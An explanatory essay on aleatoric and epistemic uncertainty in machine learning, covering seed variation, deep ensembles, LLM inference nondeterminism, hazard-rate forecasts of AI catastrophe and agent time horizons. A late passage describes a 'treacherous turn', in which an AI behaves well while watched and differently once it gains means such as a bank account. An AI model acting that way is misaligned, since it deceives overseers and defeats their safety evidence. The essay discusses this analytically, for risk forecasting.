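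The post objects to the label "aleatoric" partly on grounds of honesty. It says people use the label when they have given themselves permission to stop thinking about an uncertainty, and then mistake the limits of their own model for a feature of the world. It accepts that the label is useful in engineering, where trying to eliminate the thermal noise in a laser sensor by learning more would be foolish.

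Commenters replied that chaos makes the demon's task impossible. One estimated that a prediction of the atoms in a gas would fail after 30 or 40 collisions if its value for the local gravitational field were off by as little as the effect of moving one electron at the edge of the visible universe by the shortest meaningful distance. An air molecule collides about 6 billion times a second, so the prediction would fail in less than seven billionths of a second. The commenter suspected that a demon with enough information to do better would collapse into a black hole.

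Another commenter argued that chaos also undermines the post's division between quantum events and everything else. Chaotic systems magnify microscopic differences until they affect large objects, so if quantum events are truly random, some of that randomness may affect how a tossed coin lands.

These replies work well for gases and perhaps for coins, but less well for training runs. Nobody can measure the starting state of a gas exactly, but a computer stores the starting weights, the data and the seed exactly. Anyone with the same files and suitably configured hardware can find the outcome, as the demon could, by running the training again. Haußmann and colleagues note that standard quantum mechanics makes radioactive decay random as a matter of physical law. A pseudo-random generator has no such randomness, although its seed might come from a physical source of noise. The determinist is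 therefore right about a run with a known seed and exact arithmetic.

Chaos still limits what the determinist can predict. A change in the last digit of one starting weight can lead to a different network, so an approximate calculation is not enough. Researchers know of no general shortcut for predicting an individual answer from the seed, so the forecaster has to run the training and learns the answer only once the network exists.

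A determinist forecaster would record every seed, turn off nondeterministic hardware operations and investigate each unexplained difference between runs. These habits help a developer reproduce a fault, but they don't improve a forecast about a run whose seed nobody has picked.

The determinist can also use the same mathematics. *It's all in your head* (2026) follows de Finetti in holding that a probability always expresses someone's degree of belief, even if chance causes the uncertainty. A theorem of de Finetti's applies to a forecaster who thinks that the order of successes and failures in a series of training runs carries no information, and that the series could continue indefinitely. That forecaster's probabilities must match the two-level model. The determinist reads p as the long-run fraction of successful runs instead of a chance, and gets the same forecasts.

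### A modelling choice

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen hold that the modeller decides whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory, which avoids the question of whether the world is deterministic. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this view more definite by defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty the available experiments could reduce.

By that definition, two people can correctly give different labels to the same uncertainty. A developer can train more networks, inspect the weights and rerun old seeds, while a customer using a chatbot over the internet can only send it requests. Both can reduce their uncertainty about the current network by testing it. But only the developer can learn how much the next version is likely to differ because of its seed, so that uncertainty is effectively aleatory for the customer.

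Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise an earlier paper for neglecting this test. The earlier paper called the ambiguity of a user's question aleatoric because it came from the data, yet proposed to reduce it by asking the user what the question meant. If a follow-up question can remove the uncertainty, it is epistemic for a chatbot that can ask one.

A forecaster who takes the pragmatic view should state what the model treats as random and which experiments could change the forecast. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, adds that a factor missing from the model does not widen the error bars. For example, a forecast based only on different seeds does not account for the possibility that the developer may also change the training data.

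The modeller has some freedom in how to treat the seed, but a model that treats it as new for every request does not match a product in which the same network answers them all.

### Conflicting definitions in machine learning

Researchers who agree that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a choice may still define the two terms differently. The ICLR Blogposts article by Kirchhof and colleagues lists nine schools of thought about them and shows that some contradict each other.

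Their main example is a learner that has narrowed the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome to either 0 or 1. How much epistemic uncertainty remains depends on the definition:

- If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, it is at its maximum, since one possibility says "never" and the other says "always".
- If it depends on how many possibilities remain, it is close to zero, since only two are left.
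- If it depends on how much training data lay near the input, the example does not contain enough information to tell.

The first two definitions can also rank states of belief in opposite orders. If a second learner considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, its Var(p), which measures disagreement, is only 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the first learner. Counting the remaining possibilities would instead give the second learner far more epistemic uncertainty.

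Suppose a developer knows that half of all training runs produce a network that always gets a certain question right, and the other half produce one that never does. An untested network from one of these runs is in the state that Kirchhof and colleagues describe. The developer could not interpret a report that its epistemic uncertainty is "high" or "low" without knowing which definition the writer used.

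Aleatoric uncertainty has the same problem. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will have some error even with infinite data. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because more data cannot remove it, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model could.

In practice, the two estimates can be hard to tell apart. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods that produce both an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate for each input. For every method, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999, so they ranked inputs in much the same order and were mostly measuring the same thing.

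Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the words "epistemic" and "aleatory", but they advise researchers to say precisely what they mean by naming the source of the uncertainty and the task that the estimate is for. A forecaster would then write "variation between seeds, with the data fixed" or "this network's error rate on medical questions". The task matters because Mucsányi and colleagues found that the best estimator for detecting wrong answers was not the best for deciding when to withhold an answer, although the two tasks sound almost identical.

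### Starting from the decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the two categories. They argue that two terms cannot cover everything researchers want to discuss, including how uncertain a prediction is, how much new data would help, how accurate the model is and how much the data vary.

Their alternative begins with a decision and a loss function, which measures how bad each action would be in each possible situation. The uncertainty is the decision-maker's expected loss from the action that currently looks best. If the decision is to name a single number and the loss is the squared error, this expected loss is the variance. If the decision is to state probabilities and the loss is a logarithmic score, it is the entropy, another common measure of spread.

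Suppose a developer has one of the networks that have a 50% chance of getting the important question right. Releasing a bad network would cost £100,000 in repairs, and holding back a good one would cost £20,000 in lost sales. The expected loss is £50,000 for release and £10,000 for holding back, so the developer should hold it back, and the uncertainty is £10,000. If repairs cost only £15,000, the expected loss for release would be £7,500, so the developer should release the network, and the uncertainty would be £7,500. The uncertainty changes with the cost of repairs even though the probability stays at 50%.

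The reducible part of the uncertainty is the amount by which new information should lower the expected loss, and it depends on how the decision-maker plans to gather that information. In the example, one test of the network would show whether it was good and remove the whole £10,000 of expected loss, so the test is worth any price below that. Training a hundred more networks would remove none of it if the developer had to decide about this one and already knew that half of all runs succeed. Before training, the developer could instead plan five runs, which would have a 97% chance of producing at least one good network, and test the results to find it.

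Bickford Smith and colleagues treat training as a deterministic calculation that takes the seed as an extra input, and they count the randomness of the seed together with the randomness in which data arrive. A forecaster using this approach would compare the value of another test, another training run and more data, without having to decide whether the seed is chance or ignorance.

The example gave the costs and probabilities, but a real developer would have to estimate them. The developer would also have to predict a test's possible results to calculate its expected benefit. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates can be poor. They also show that when data are scarce, a popular formula for epistemic uncertainty can give a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove.

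They also warn that a model's uncertainty is not a reliable sign of whether to trust the model, because its probabilities may not match reality. The developer's 50% would be useless if it came from training runs that used a different procedure. So they keep a model's uncertainty separate from its measured performance and recommend checking predictions against an outside source. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) responds by adding that outside check to the measure of risk itself, as a bias term.

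## Estimating a network's uncertainty by training it several times

A network that classifies pictures normally gives a probability for each class, such as 90% cat and 10% dog, but these probabilities can be far too confident when a picture is unlike the training data. To get more evidence about which answers to trust, a developer can repeat the training with different random seeds, show all the resulting networks the same picture and see how much their answers differ. Networks used together in this way form an ensemble.

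The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits the modern version of the method to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who proposed it in 2017 as "deep ensembles". The average of the networks' outputs is the prediction, and researchers commonly read the spread around it as epistemic uncertainty. Networks that fit the training data should agree where the data determine the answer, but different seeds may lead to different answers where the data leave it open.

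### Splitting the total

For a choice between two classes, the usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy. If p is the probability of one class, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

It is zero when p is 0% or 100%, about 0.47 bits at 90% or 10%, and 1 bit at 50%. Let pₘ be the probability from member m of the ensemble, and let p̄ be the average over all members. Then

h(p̄) = average of h(pₘ) + mutual information

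The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The average entropy of the members counts as aleatoric, because it measures how uncertain each network's own prediction is. The mutual information counts as epistemic. If one member, picked at random, had the right probabilities, the mutual information would be how much someone could learn about the answer, on average, by finding out which member it was.

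The table shows three ensembles looking at a picture that may be a cat.

| Members' probabilities for "cat" | Total | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half 100%, half 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The averaged prediction is 50% in every case. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare the first two cases to groups of doctors. In one group, every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis. In the other, the doctors confidently contradict one another, so a patient would have good reason to look for a test that shows who is right.

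The split has the same structure as the two-level model, with entropy in place of variance. The epistemic share depends on which measure is used. In the last row, it is 53% by entropy and 64% by variance (0.16 out of 0.25). For networks that predict a number, researchers normally use variance. Each member outputs a prediction and an estimate of the noise around it. The average of the noise estimates is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predictions is the epistemic part.

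A network in the ensemble may output 50% because the outcome is random, or because its training rewarded hedging between two possibilities that it could not tell apart. The formula counts the uncertainty as aleatoric in both cases.

### What different seeds leave out

Jiménez and colleagues argue that estimates of this kind are incomplete. They break down the error that a training procedure can be expected to make on a given input, averaged over all the datasets and seeds it might use. For squared error, this gives

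expected squared error = noise + bias² + data variance + procedural variance

Noise is the randomness of the outcome. Bias is the gap between the true average outcome and the average prediction over all datasets and seeds. Procedural variance is the variation between seeds with the dataset fixed, averaged over datasets. Data variance is the variation between possible datasets after averaging over seeds. Jiménez and colleagues count everything except noise as epistemic.

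All the members of a standard ensemble learn from the same dataset, so their disagreement measures only procedural uncertainty. If the training data for a taxi-fare network happen to include two trips stuck behind an accident, every member learns from the same two trips. Their disagreement doesn't reveal bias either, since members that are all wrong by the same amount make the same prediction.

A shared error can even appear in the results as noise. A network that estimates its own noise outputs a prediction f̂ and a variance v, and training minimises the average of

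(y − f̂)² / 2v + ln(v) / 2

where y is the observed outcome. For a given f̂, this is smallest when v equals the average squared error, which is the true noise variance plus the square of the network's own mistake. Suppose the true average is 20, the noise variance is 1 and every member predicts 23. Each member will then learn a variance of 1 + 3², or 10. The ensemble's estimates attribute all of this to noise and none to ignorance, although nine-tenths of it comes from an error that a better network would not make.

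Errors like this can persist because developers deliberately limit how closely a network fits its training data. For example, they may stop training early or penalise large weights to keep the network from memorising noise. This may also make the network smooth over real detail.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an artificial curve,

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

where x lies between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of x². Between 0 and 0.4 the curve swings up and down about seven and a half times, with very little noise. From 0.4 to 1 it falls smoothly, but the noise is much larger. A good method should therefore find high epistemic uncertainty and little noise on the left.

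The ensemble gave nearly the opposite result. Its members missed the swings on the left but made similar predictions there, so the epistemic estimate was low and the missed swings were counted as noise. With 100 training points, the average bias over the whole curve was 0.147, while the variance between members was only 0.007, or a standard deviation of about 0.08. With 500 points, the variance fell to 0.004, but the bias was still 0.100.

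The researchers could generate as much data as they liked, so they measured how much predictions vary when the dataset changes too. They drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. With 100 points per dataset, the total variance was 0.041, about six times the ensemble's estimate. The ensemble's omission of data uncertainty probably doesn't fully explain that gap, because procedural uncertainty was the larger part of the total at almost every point on the curve.

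A test with real data fits their argument better. They divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 groups and trained five networks on each group to predict the logarithm of the journey time. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. An ensemble trained on a similar amount of data gave an estimate of 0.0083, 86% of the procedural variance but only 64% of the total.

Giving each member a different sample of the training data did not help when Jiménez and colleagues tried it with the taxi trips. They got 0.0082, no better than before. Resampling a dataset cannot supply the examples that a new dataset would contain.

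Varying the data can also make the disagreement harder to interpret. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) looked at studies of medical image segmentation, in which a network marks the outline of an organ or tumour. Of ten studies that claimed to use a deep ensemble, seven had trained the networks on different parts of the data. On each of three sets of medical images, the researchers compared two ensembles of five networks. In one ensemble, every network was trained on all the data with its own seed, and in the other, each network was trained on a different 80% of the data.

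Both kinds of ensemble drew equally accurate outlines. The ensemble with different seeds had a calibration error 7% to 13% lower, so its stated confidence matched its accuracy better. Each of its networks had 25% more training data, which may account for part of the difference. This ensemble was also slightly better at identifying the images with the worst outlines, but none of those gains was marked as statistically significant. On two of the three datasets, disagreement between networks trained on different data better predicted where human experts disagreed with one another.

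Jiménez and colleagues advise users in safety-critical work to treat an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and to check for bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data from the same source as the training data will reveal a bias on familiar inputs, but not a bias that affects only inputs missing from that source.

### A question that more training data cannot answer

Much of the machine-learning literature defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data can remove, or, in Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal's influential 2017 wording, "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Researchers who use this definition often measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Robin Young of the University of Cambridge proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other.

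Young's example works like the fair coin and the coin with two heads or two tails. Inputs come from two regions. In region 0, every outcome is a fair coin flip. In region 1, every outcome is the same, and a hidden fair bit determines whether it is 0 or 1. The task is to predict outcomes in region 1 using training data only from region 0.

The outcomes in region 0 don't depend on the hidden bit, so even a million of them leave the uncertainty about region 1 at one bit. All of it is mutual information, because the hidden bit determines the outcome in region 1. A single observation from region 1 would remove the uncertainty.

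The whole bit is epistemic according to the measure, and the aleatoric part is zero. But no amount of further training data removes that bit, so it has to be aleatoric under the definition. The measure and the definition therefore contradict each other, and a researcher has to give up one of them.

One reply is that "enough data" was never meant to exclude data from elsewhere. Young accepts that few researchers would defend the narrow reading if asked, but notes that many systems are built on it. Some respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source, which would waste money in this case. Allowing data from elsewhere also changes the definition, because whether an uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data someone can collect. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only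 data from a different source would remove.

The proof assumes that the training data contain nothing from region 1. If 1 training example in 10,000 came from there, enough data would eventually settle the question. But a developer with 1,000 examples would have a 90% chance of having none from region 1, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of at least one. The proof therefore covers an extreme case, but rare inputs cause much the same difficulty with any realistic amount of data.

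In a noisier version, the outcome in region 1 has either a 90% or a 10% chance of being 1, depending on the hidden bit. The uncertainty is then 0.53 bits epistemic and 0.47 bits aleatoric, the same split as in an ensemble where half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%. One observation from region 1 lowers the epistemic part to 0.21 bits. Further observations reduce it towards zero, while the aleatoric part stays at 0.47 bits.

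New information can also increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins out of sight, and a sensor shows only whether they match. Before the reading, knowing how the first coin landed would not help predict the second, so in a model whose unknown is the first coin, the uncertainty about the second is entirely aleatoric. After the reading, knowing the first coin would reveal the second, so the same uncertainty is entirely epistemic, even though the forecast for the second coin is still 50% heads.

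Young found a small effect of this kind in an experiment with two candidate models that were identical within the range of the training data but differed outside it. As the number of training points grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty about a point outside the range rose at every step, from 0.0166 to 0.0209 bits, in line with the theory.

This suggests a test of whether ordinary training data contain information about a question. If epistemic uncertainty about the question falls significantly as the data accumulate, they must contain some. The test detected a fall in all ten trials with informative data and in none of the ten with uninformative data. It requires calculating epistemic uncertainty reliably, which Young could do because the candidate models were known, but a developer with an ordinary network cannot. Finding no fall also would not prove that more data are useless, since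 the fall might be slow.

### When disagreement depends on the training procedure

An ensemble would give the right answer in the noisy version of Young's example if half its members output 90% for region 1 and the other half output 10%. Young proves that, under certain conditions, training removes this disagreement among the members.

The proof concerns networks that learn from many tasks, each with its own hidden bit. It assumes that the networks can represent the best possible forecast, that this forecast is unique, and that with enough training every seed gets arbitrarily close to it. It also assumes that the measure of disagreement is bounded, changes smoothly and equals zero when all members agree. The data in each task do not reveal the hidden bit, so the best forecast is 50%. Every member learns to output 50%, and the disagreement disappears. The ensemble therefore gives the split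 in the first row of the table, although the correct split is in the third row.

In Young's experiment, small networks were given 12 uninformative coin flips from each task and had to predict an outcome in region 1. The average epistemic estimate from ensembles of eight networks fell from 0.33 bits after 10 updates to 0.0005 bits after 30,000, while the correct value remained 0.53 bits. The early estimate was closer only because the networks still differed in their random starting weights.

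Disagreement between members can also overstate epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model has two weights and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a target of 3. Training moves w₁ to 3, but w₂ has no effect on this example, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its random starting value. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the prediction equals the starting value of w₂. If the developer draws starting weights with a standard deviation of α, the variance between members' predictions for this input is α². Doubling α therefore quadruples the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, even though the developer knows just as much about the problem as before.

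Young proves the general result for linear models with more weights than training examples, noiseless data and training in very small steps. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct variance, so it is correct only if the developer happens to choose α equal to τ. Ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples, matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

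The advice to treat an ensemble's estimate as a lower bound also has limits, because a large α makes the estimate too high. Heiss and colleagues similarly point out that in ordinary networks, the learning rate, batch size, dropout and starting weights all affect how much ensemble members differ, and that developers usually choose these settings for other reasons.

Neither of Young's proofs applies directly to a typical deep ensemble, which is neither linear nor trained on endless fresh tasks. Young expects practical ensembles to fall somewhere between the two cases. The proofs show that disagreement among an ensemble's members need not match epistemic uncertainty, but experiments are needed to determine how often it is still useful.

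### Where disagreement predicts errors

Users mostly want a warning when an answer is likely to be wrong. Disagreement between the trained networks can provide one even if it doesn't accurately measure epistemic uncertainty, as long as it is higher on the inputs where the network makes mistakes.

In some tasks, an ensemble's uncertainty clearly matches a network's errors better than a single network's uncertainty does. *RADMI* (2026) compared several uncertainty estimates with maps of the pixels that a network had labelled wrongly. The ensemble's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.72 with these errors, compared with 0.49 for the entropy of a single network's output. The paper's own method, a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation, reached 0.54.

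Disagreement between networks may be most useful when inputs change. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained three networks from different seeds to outline brain tumours. On 271 ordinary scans, the ensemble was only slightly better than a single network at indicating which parts of an outline were wrong. The researchers then artificially degraded the scans. With severely uneven brightness, the single network's calibration error rose by about 25%, but its average uncertainty rose by only 5%, while the disagreement between the three networks rose by 23%. With severe blurring, the disagreement rose by 31%.

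These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat because disagreement here is a variance. A 23% rise in variance is only an 11% rise in standard deviation, though that is still about twice the single network's response. Disagreement also became slightly worse at locating the errors within a scan as the damage increased. It was better at showing that something was wrong with a scan than at showing where the outline was wrong. The researchers tested artificial damage, not scans from unfamiliar hospitals. They used three networks because each took about 29 hours to train.

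How well disagreement between networks predicts error can depend heavily on how much the test cases differ from the training data. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) used artificial data to test ensembles of five networks that estimated how a treatment would affect each individual. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.83 with the error when the test cases were very different from the training data. When the differences were moderate or mild, the correlation was about 0.04, because the five networks had learned almost the same thing. In those cases, it worked better to use a single network, leave dropout switched on after training, and measure how much repeated answers varied. Applying this method to one part of the network gave correlations of 0.34 and 0.39.

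Ensembles can also produce error bands that are much too narrow. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten networks trained from different seeds to predict the results of simulated crashes. The ensemble's error bands should have contained the correct value 95% of the time, but on five test crashes they contained it only 42% of the time on average. Nine of the networks had nearly identical average errors, between 2.45% and 2.50%. The tenth had trained poorly and had an error of 6.69%, which must have widened the bands, but they were still too narrow. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which deals with similar engineering models, explains this more generally by noting that networks that arrive at similar solutions produce narrow bands even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

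An ensemble may be worth training even if disagreement among its networks is a poor warning of error, because averaging their outputs often improves predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found this improvement in language models, and most of it remained when only the starting weights or only the data order varied. The survey concludes that ensembles have consistently beaten other common methods in independent comparisons, although their apparent advantage narrows once developers calibrate the individual networks.

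Developers can also correct an ensemble's uncertainty after training. The method of Heiss and colleagues adjusts one number that makes every member more or less confident and another that stretches or shrinks the differences between members. The developer chooses the pair that gives the best predictions on labelled examples kept out of training. On most of the text-classification tasks they tried, five networks corrected this way did better than fifty with a standard correction, though these ensembles mixed different kinds of network as well as different seeds. The adjustment needs labelled examples that resemble the inputs in use. It also cannot reveal an error that all the members share, because there is then no difference between them to stretch.

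## Forecasting failures over many uses of one network

Training several networks shows how much training results can vary, but most users deal with a single network, which answers every request with the same weights. To forecast how often it will fail over months of use, they need to know what still changes from one request to the next.

### What varies when the weights do not

A network's inputs vary from one use to the next, as an ordinary program's do. Many networks' outputs are also partly random. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

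A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. If the network gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the software picks it with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens j

Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the more probable token.

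Even with no random draw left, the same question often gets different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) rejects many engineers' explanation that graphics processors add numbers in whatever order their parts happen to finish. This can occur in training, but the calculations behind a language model's answer normally do not depend on which part finishes first. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave identical results.

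The main cause is that a server saves time by processing requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each part of the processor can add up the numbers for one request by itself. When it is small, this would leave some parts idle, so the software may split one long sum among several of them. The order of addition, and therefore the rounding, depends on the size of the batch. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text then continues from that token.

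The researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large language model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 answers gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers used the same order of addition for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, fixing the order increased the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 to 42 seconds.

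The server is deterministic, because the same set of requests always produces the same set of answers. But a user cannot see other people's concurrent requests, so the batch size is random to the user, much like the timing that triggers a Heisenbug.

Other studies found further numerical causes. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same hardware with two 16-bit number formats, always taking the most probable token. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and the test. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of graphics processors also affect the output, especially for models that write long chains of reasoning, where an early difference can change more of the text that follows.

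A different output may be just as correct as the original, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0. The accuracy a developer reports from one such run may therefore depend partly on the load on the server.

### Repeatable but not understood

Developers can now remove most of this variation if they accept slower answers. *CoRun* (2026) notes that SGLang and vLLM, two programs for running language models, can also serve identical outputs. The network then behaves like a deterministic program and, like one, can still fail on inputs that nobody has tried.

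A network that answers yes-or-no questions might give the right answer a probability of 60% on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. At temperature 1 it is right half the time, and someone who repeats a question may get a different answer. At temperature 0 it is always right on the first half and always wrong on the second, so it is still right half the time.

For someone who keeps asking one question without knowing which half it belongs to, removing the randomness is like exchanging the coin with a 40% or 60% chance of heads for the coin with two heads or two tails. The aleatory term for a single answer falls from 0.24 to 0, and the epistemic term rises from 0.01 to 0.25. The remaining uncertainty is all epistemic, and one test per question is now enough to remove it.

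*Deterministic, But Not Reliable*, an essay on the Thinking Machines work, argues that repeatable mistakes can be harder to notice. A user who gets two different answers has reason to doubt both, while a wrong answer that never changes may look authoritative. A jailbreak that always works is also more useful to an attacker than one that works occasionally. The essay still favours repeatable outputs for research and audits, because engineers can more easily study a failure that happens every time.

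### A 5% risk in the first month

Suppose that running a certain AI system for a month has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. It is tempting to conclude that running it for five years is almost certain to cause one. If each month carries a separate 5% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 60 months is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

But the 5% might instead reflect uncertainty about the system itself. Perhaps there is a 95% chance that it is completely safe and a 5% chance that it will cause a catastrophe as soon as someone runs it. The risk over 60 months is then still 5%. If the first day passes without a catastrophe, the system must be safe, and the remaining risk is zero.

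Real doubts usually lie between these extremes. For example, a forecaster might give even odds that the system is safe or that it carries an independent 10% risk of catastrophe every month. The risk in the first month is half of 10%, again 5%. Over 60 months, the risk is half of 1 − 0.9^60, or about 50%, because a dangerous system would almost certainly have caused a catastrophe by then.

| Belief about the system | Risk in the first month | Risk over 12 months | Risk over 60 months |
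|---|---|---|---|
| A separate 5% risk every month | 5% | 46% | 95% |
| Either safe or certain to fail at once | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Either safe or a 10% risk every month | 5% | 36% | 50% |

Sixty copies of one network running at once also share whatever danger is in its weights, so their risks are not independent.

### Why the hazard rate falls

The hazard rate is the probability of failing in the next period, given no failure so far. To find it for the forecaster with even odds, start with the chance that the first n months are quiet:

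S(n) = ½ + ½ × 0.9^n

The chance that the catastrophe comes in the following month is S(n) − S(n+1). Dividing this by S(n), since the first n months were quiet, gives

hazard rate after n quiet months = 0.1 × 0.9^n / (1 + 0.9^n)

After 12 quiet months, 0.9^12 is about 0.282, so the hazard rate is 0.0282/1.282, or 2.2%.

| Quiet months so far | Probability that the system is dangerous | Risk in the next month |
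|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 6 | 35% | 3.5% |
| 12 | 22% | 2.2% |
| 24 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 0.02% |

As with a run of clean tests, only the forecaster's belief has changed. If the system is dangerous, its monthly risk is still 10%.

The fall does not depend on these particular numbers. Let h be the system's true monthly risk, which stays constant, and let the forecaster's beliefs about h have mean m and variance V. The risk this month is m. The probability of surviving this month and failing in the next is the expected value of h(1−h), which equals m − m² − V. Dividing by the probability of surviving this month, 1−m, gives the new hazard rate:

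m − V/(1−m)

Each quiet month lowers the hazard rate by V/(1−m), where V is the same epistemic term as Var(p) in the two-level model. In the example, V is 0.0025, and the first quiet month lowers the hazard rate from 5% to 4.74%. If the forecaster is certain that h is 5%, V is zero and the hazard rate never changes.

### What makes a risk compound

Aleatory risks usually compound and epistemic risks usually do not, but both have exceptions. The calculation 1 − 0.95^60 requires the months to be independent, and classifying the uncertainty as aleatory or epistemic does not establish whether they are.

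The risk from a chance event that happens only once does not compound. Suppose a random process in training gives an AI system a 95% chance of good values and a 5% chance of bad ones. Before training, this uncertainty is aleatory. But a system with good values stays safe, so the risk is 5% after a month and still 5% after a decade.

The risk of at least one failure can grow with repeated use if each use might expose a different weakness. Suppose a system fails badly on 1% of possible questions, and nobody knows which ones. The weights determine which questions cause failures, so the uncertainty about any given question is epistemic. If a user asks 100 unrelated questions, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Asking the same question 100 times would leave the risk at 1%, provided the system always gives the same answer. Most people's questions fall somewhere between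 these cases, since they return to the same few subjects.

Doubt about which model is right can also raise a long-run forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a single 5% risk of failure at the start, then allows a 10% chance that the 5% risk recurs independently every month. The first month's risk is still 5%, but the risk over 60 months rises from 5% to about 14%.

Engineers who run large computer services see a mixture of these patterns. New hardware and new code often fail soon after deployment, and those that survive then fail at a low, fairly steady rate from causes such as worn parts or unusual inputs. A monthly failure rate estimated from the first few weeks would greatly exaggerate the later risk.

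A forecaster could avoid some of these mistakes by estimating the total risk over the planned period directly, instead of guessing a rate per month or per second and multiplying. But a rate is still useful if the owner may switch the system off early, or if most of the risk comes late enough to leave time to prepare.

### When quiet months teach little

The falling hazard rate depends on the assumption that a dangerous system would have had a real chance of causing a catastrophe in each quiet month. That may not be true of an advanced AI system, which might behave well while people are watching it closely or while it lacks the means to do serious harm, then behave differently once the situation changes. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. Quiet operation is still some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence against this kind of danger.

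Suppose the forecaster divides the 50% chance of danger equally between two possibilities. The first is that the system carries a 10% risk every month. The second is that it is harmless now but would be dangerous if it controlled its own bank account, which it does not yet have. After 12 quiet months, the probability of the monthly danger has fallen from 25% to 9%. The probability of the dormant danger has risen from 25% to 30%, because the quiet months are evidence against the monthly danger but not against the dormant one.

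The record provides no evidence about what would happen after someone opened the account, though it looks reassuring because the next month's risk has fallen from 2.5% to 0.9%. The program that could not handle 29 February had the same kind of record. It worked for four years before reaching the date on which it was certain to fail.

### AI agents on long tasks

There are data on how often AI agents fail, though none on repeated AI catastrophes. An agent is a language model that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives agents tasks of different lengths, measured by how long each task takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

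Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate for every minute that a human would need. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T₅₀ as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. One possible reason is that a long task contains many steps and the agent fails if it gets any of them wrong. If so, agents must be poor at recovering from mistakes.

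If the hazard rate is constant, the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times as long as its 50% horizon. For a 99% success rate, the ratio is about 1/70. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80% horizons are generally 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant hazard rate predicts a factor of about 3.

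In February 2026 Ord withdrew the idea. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

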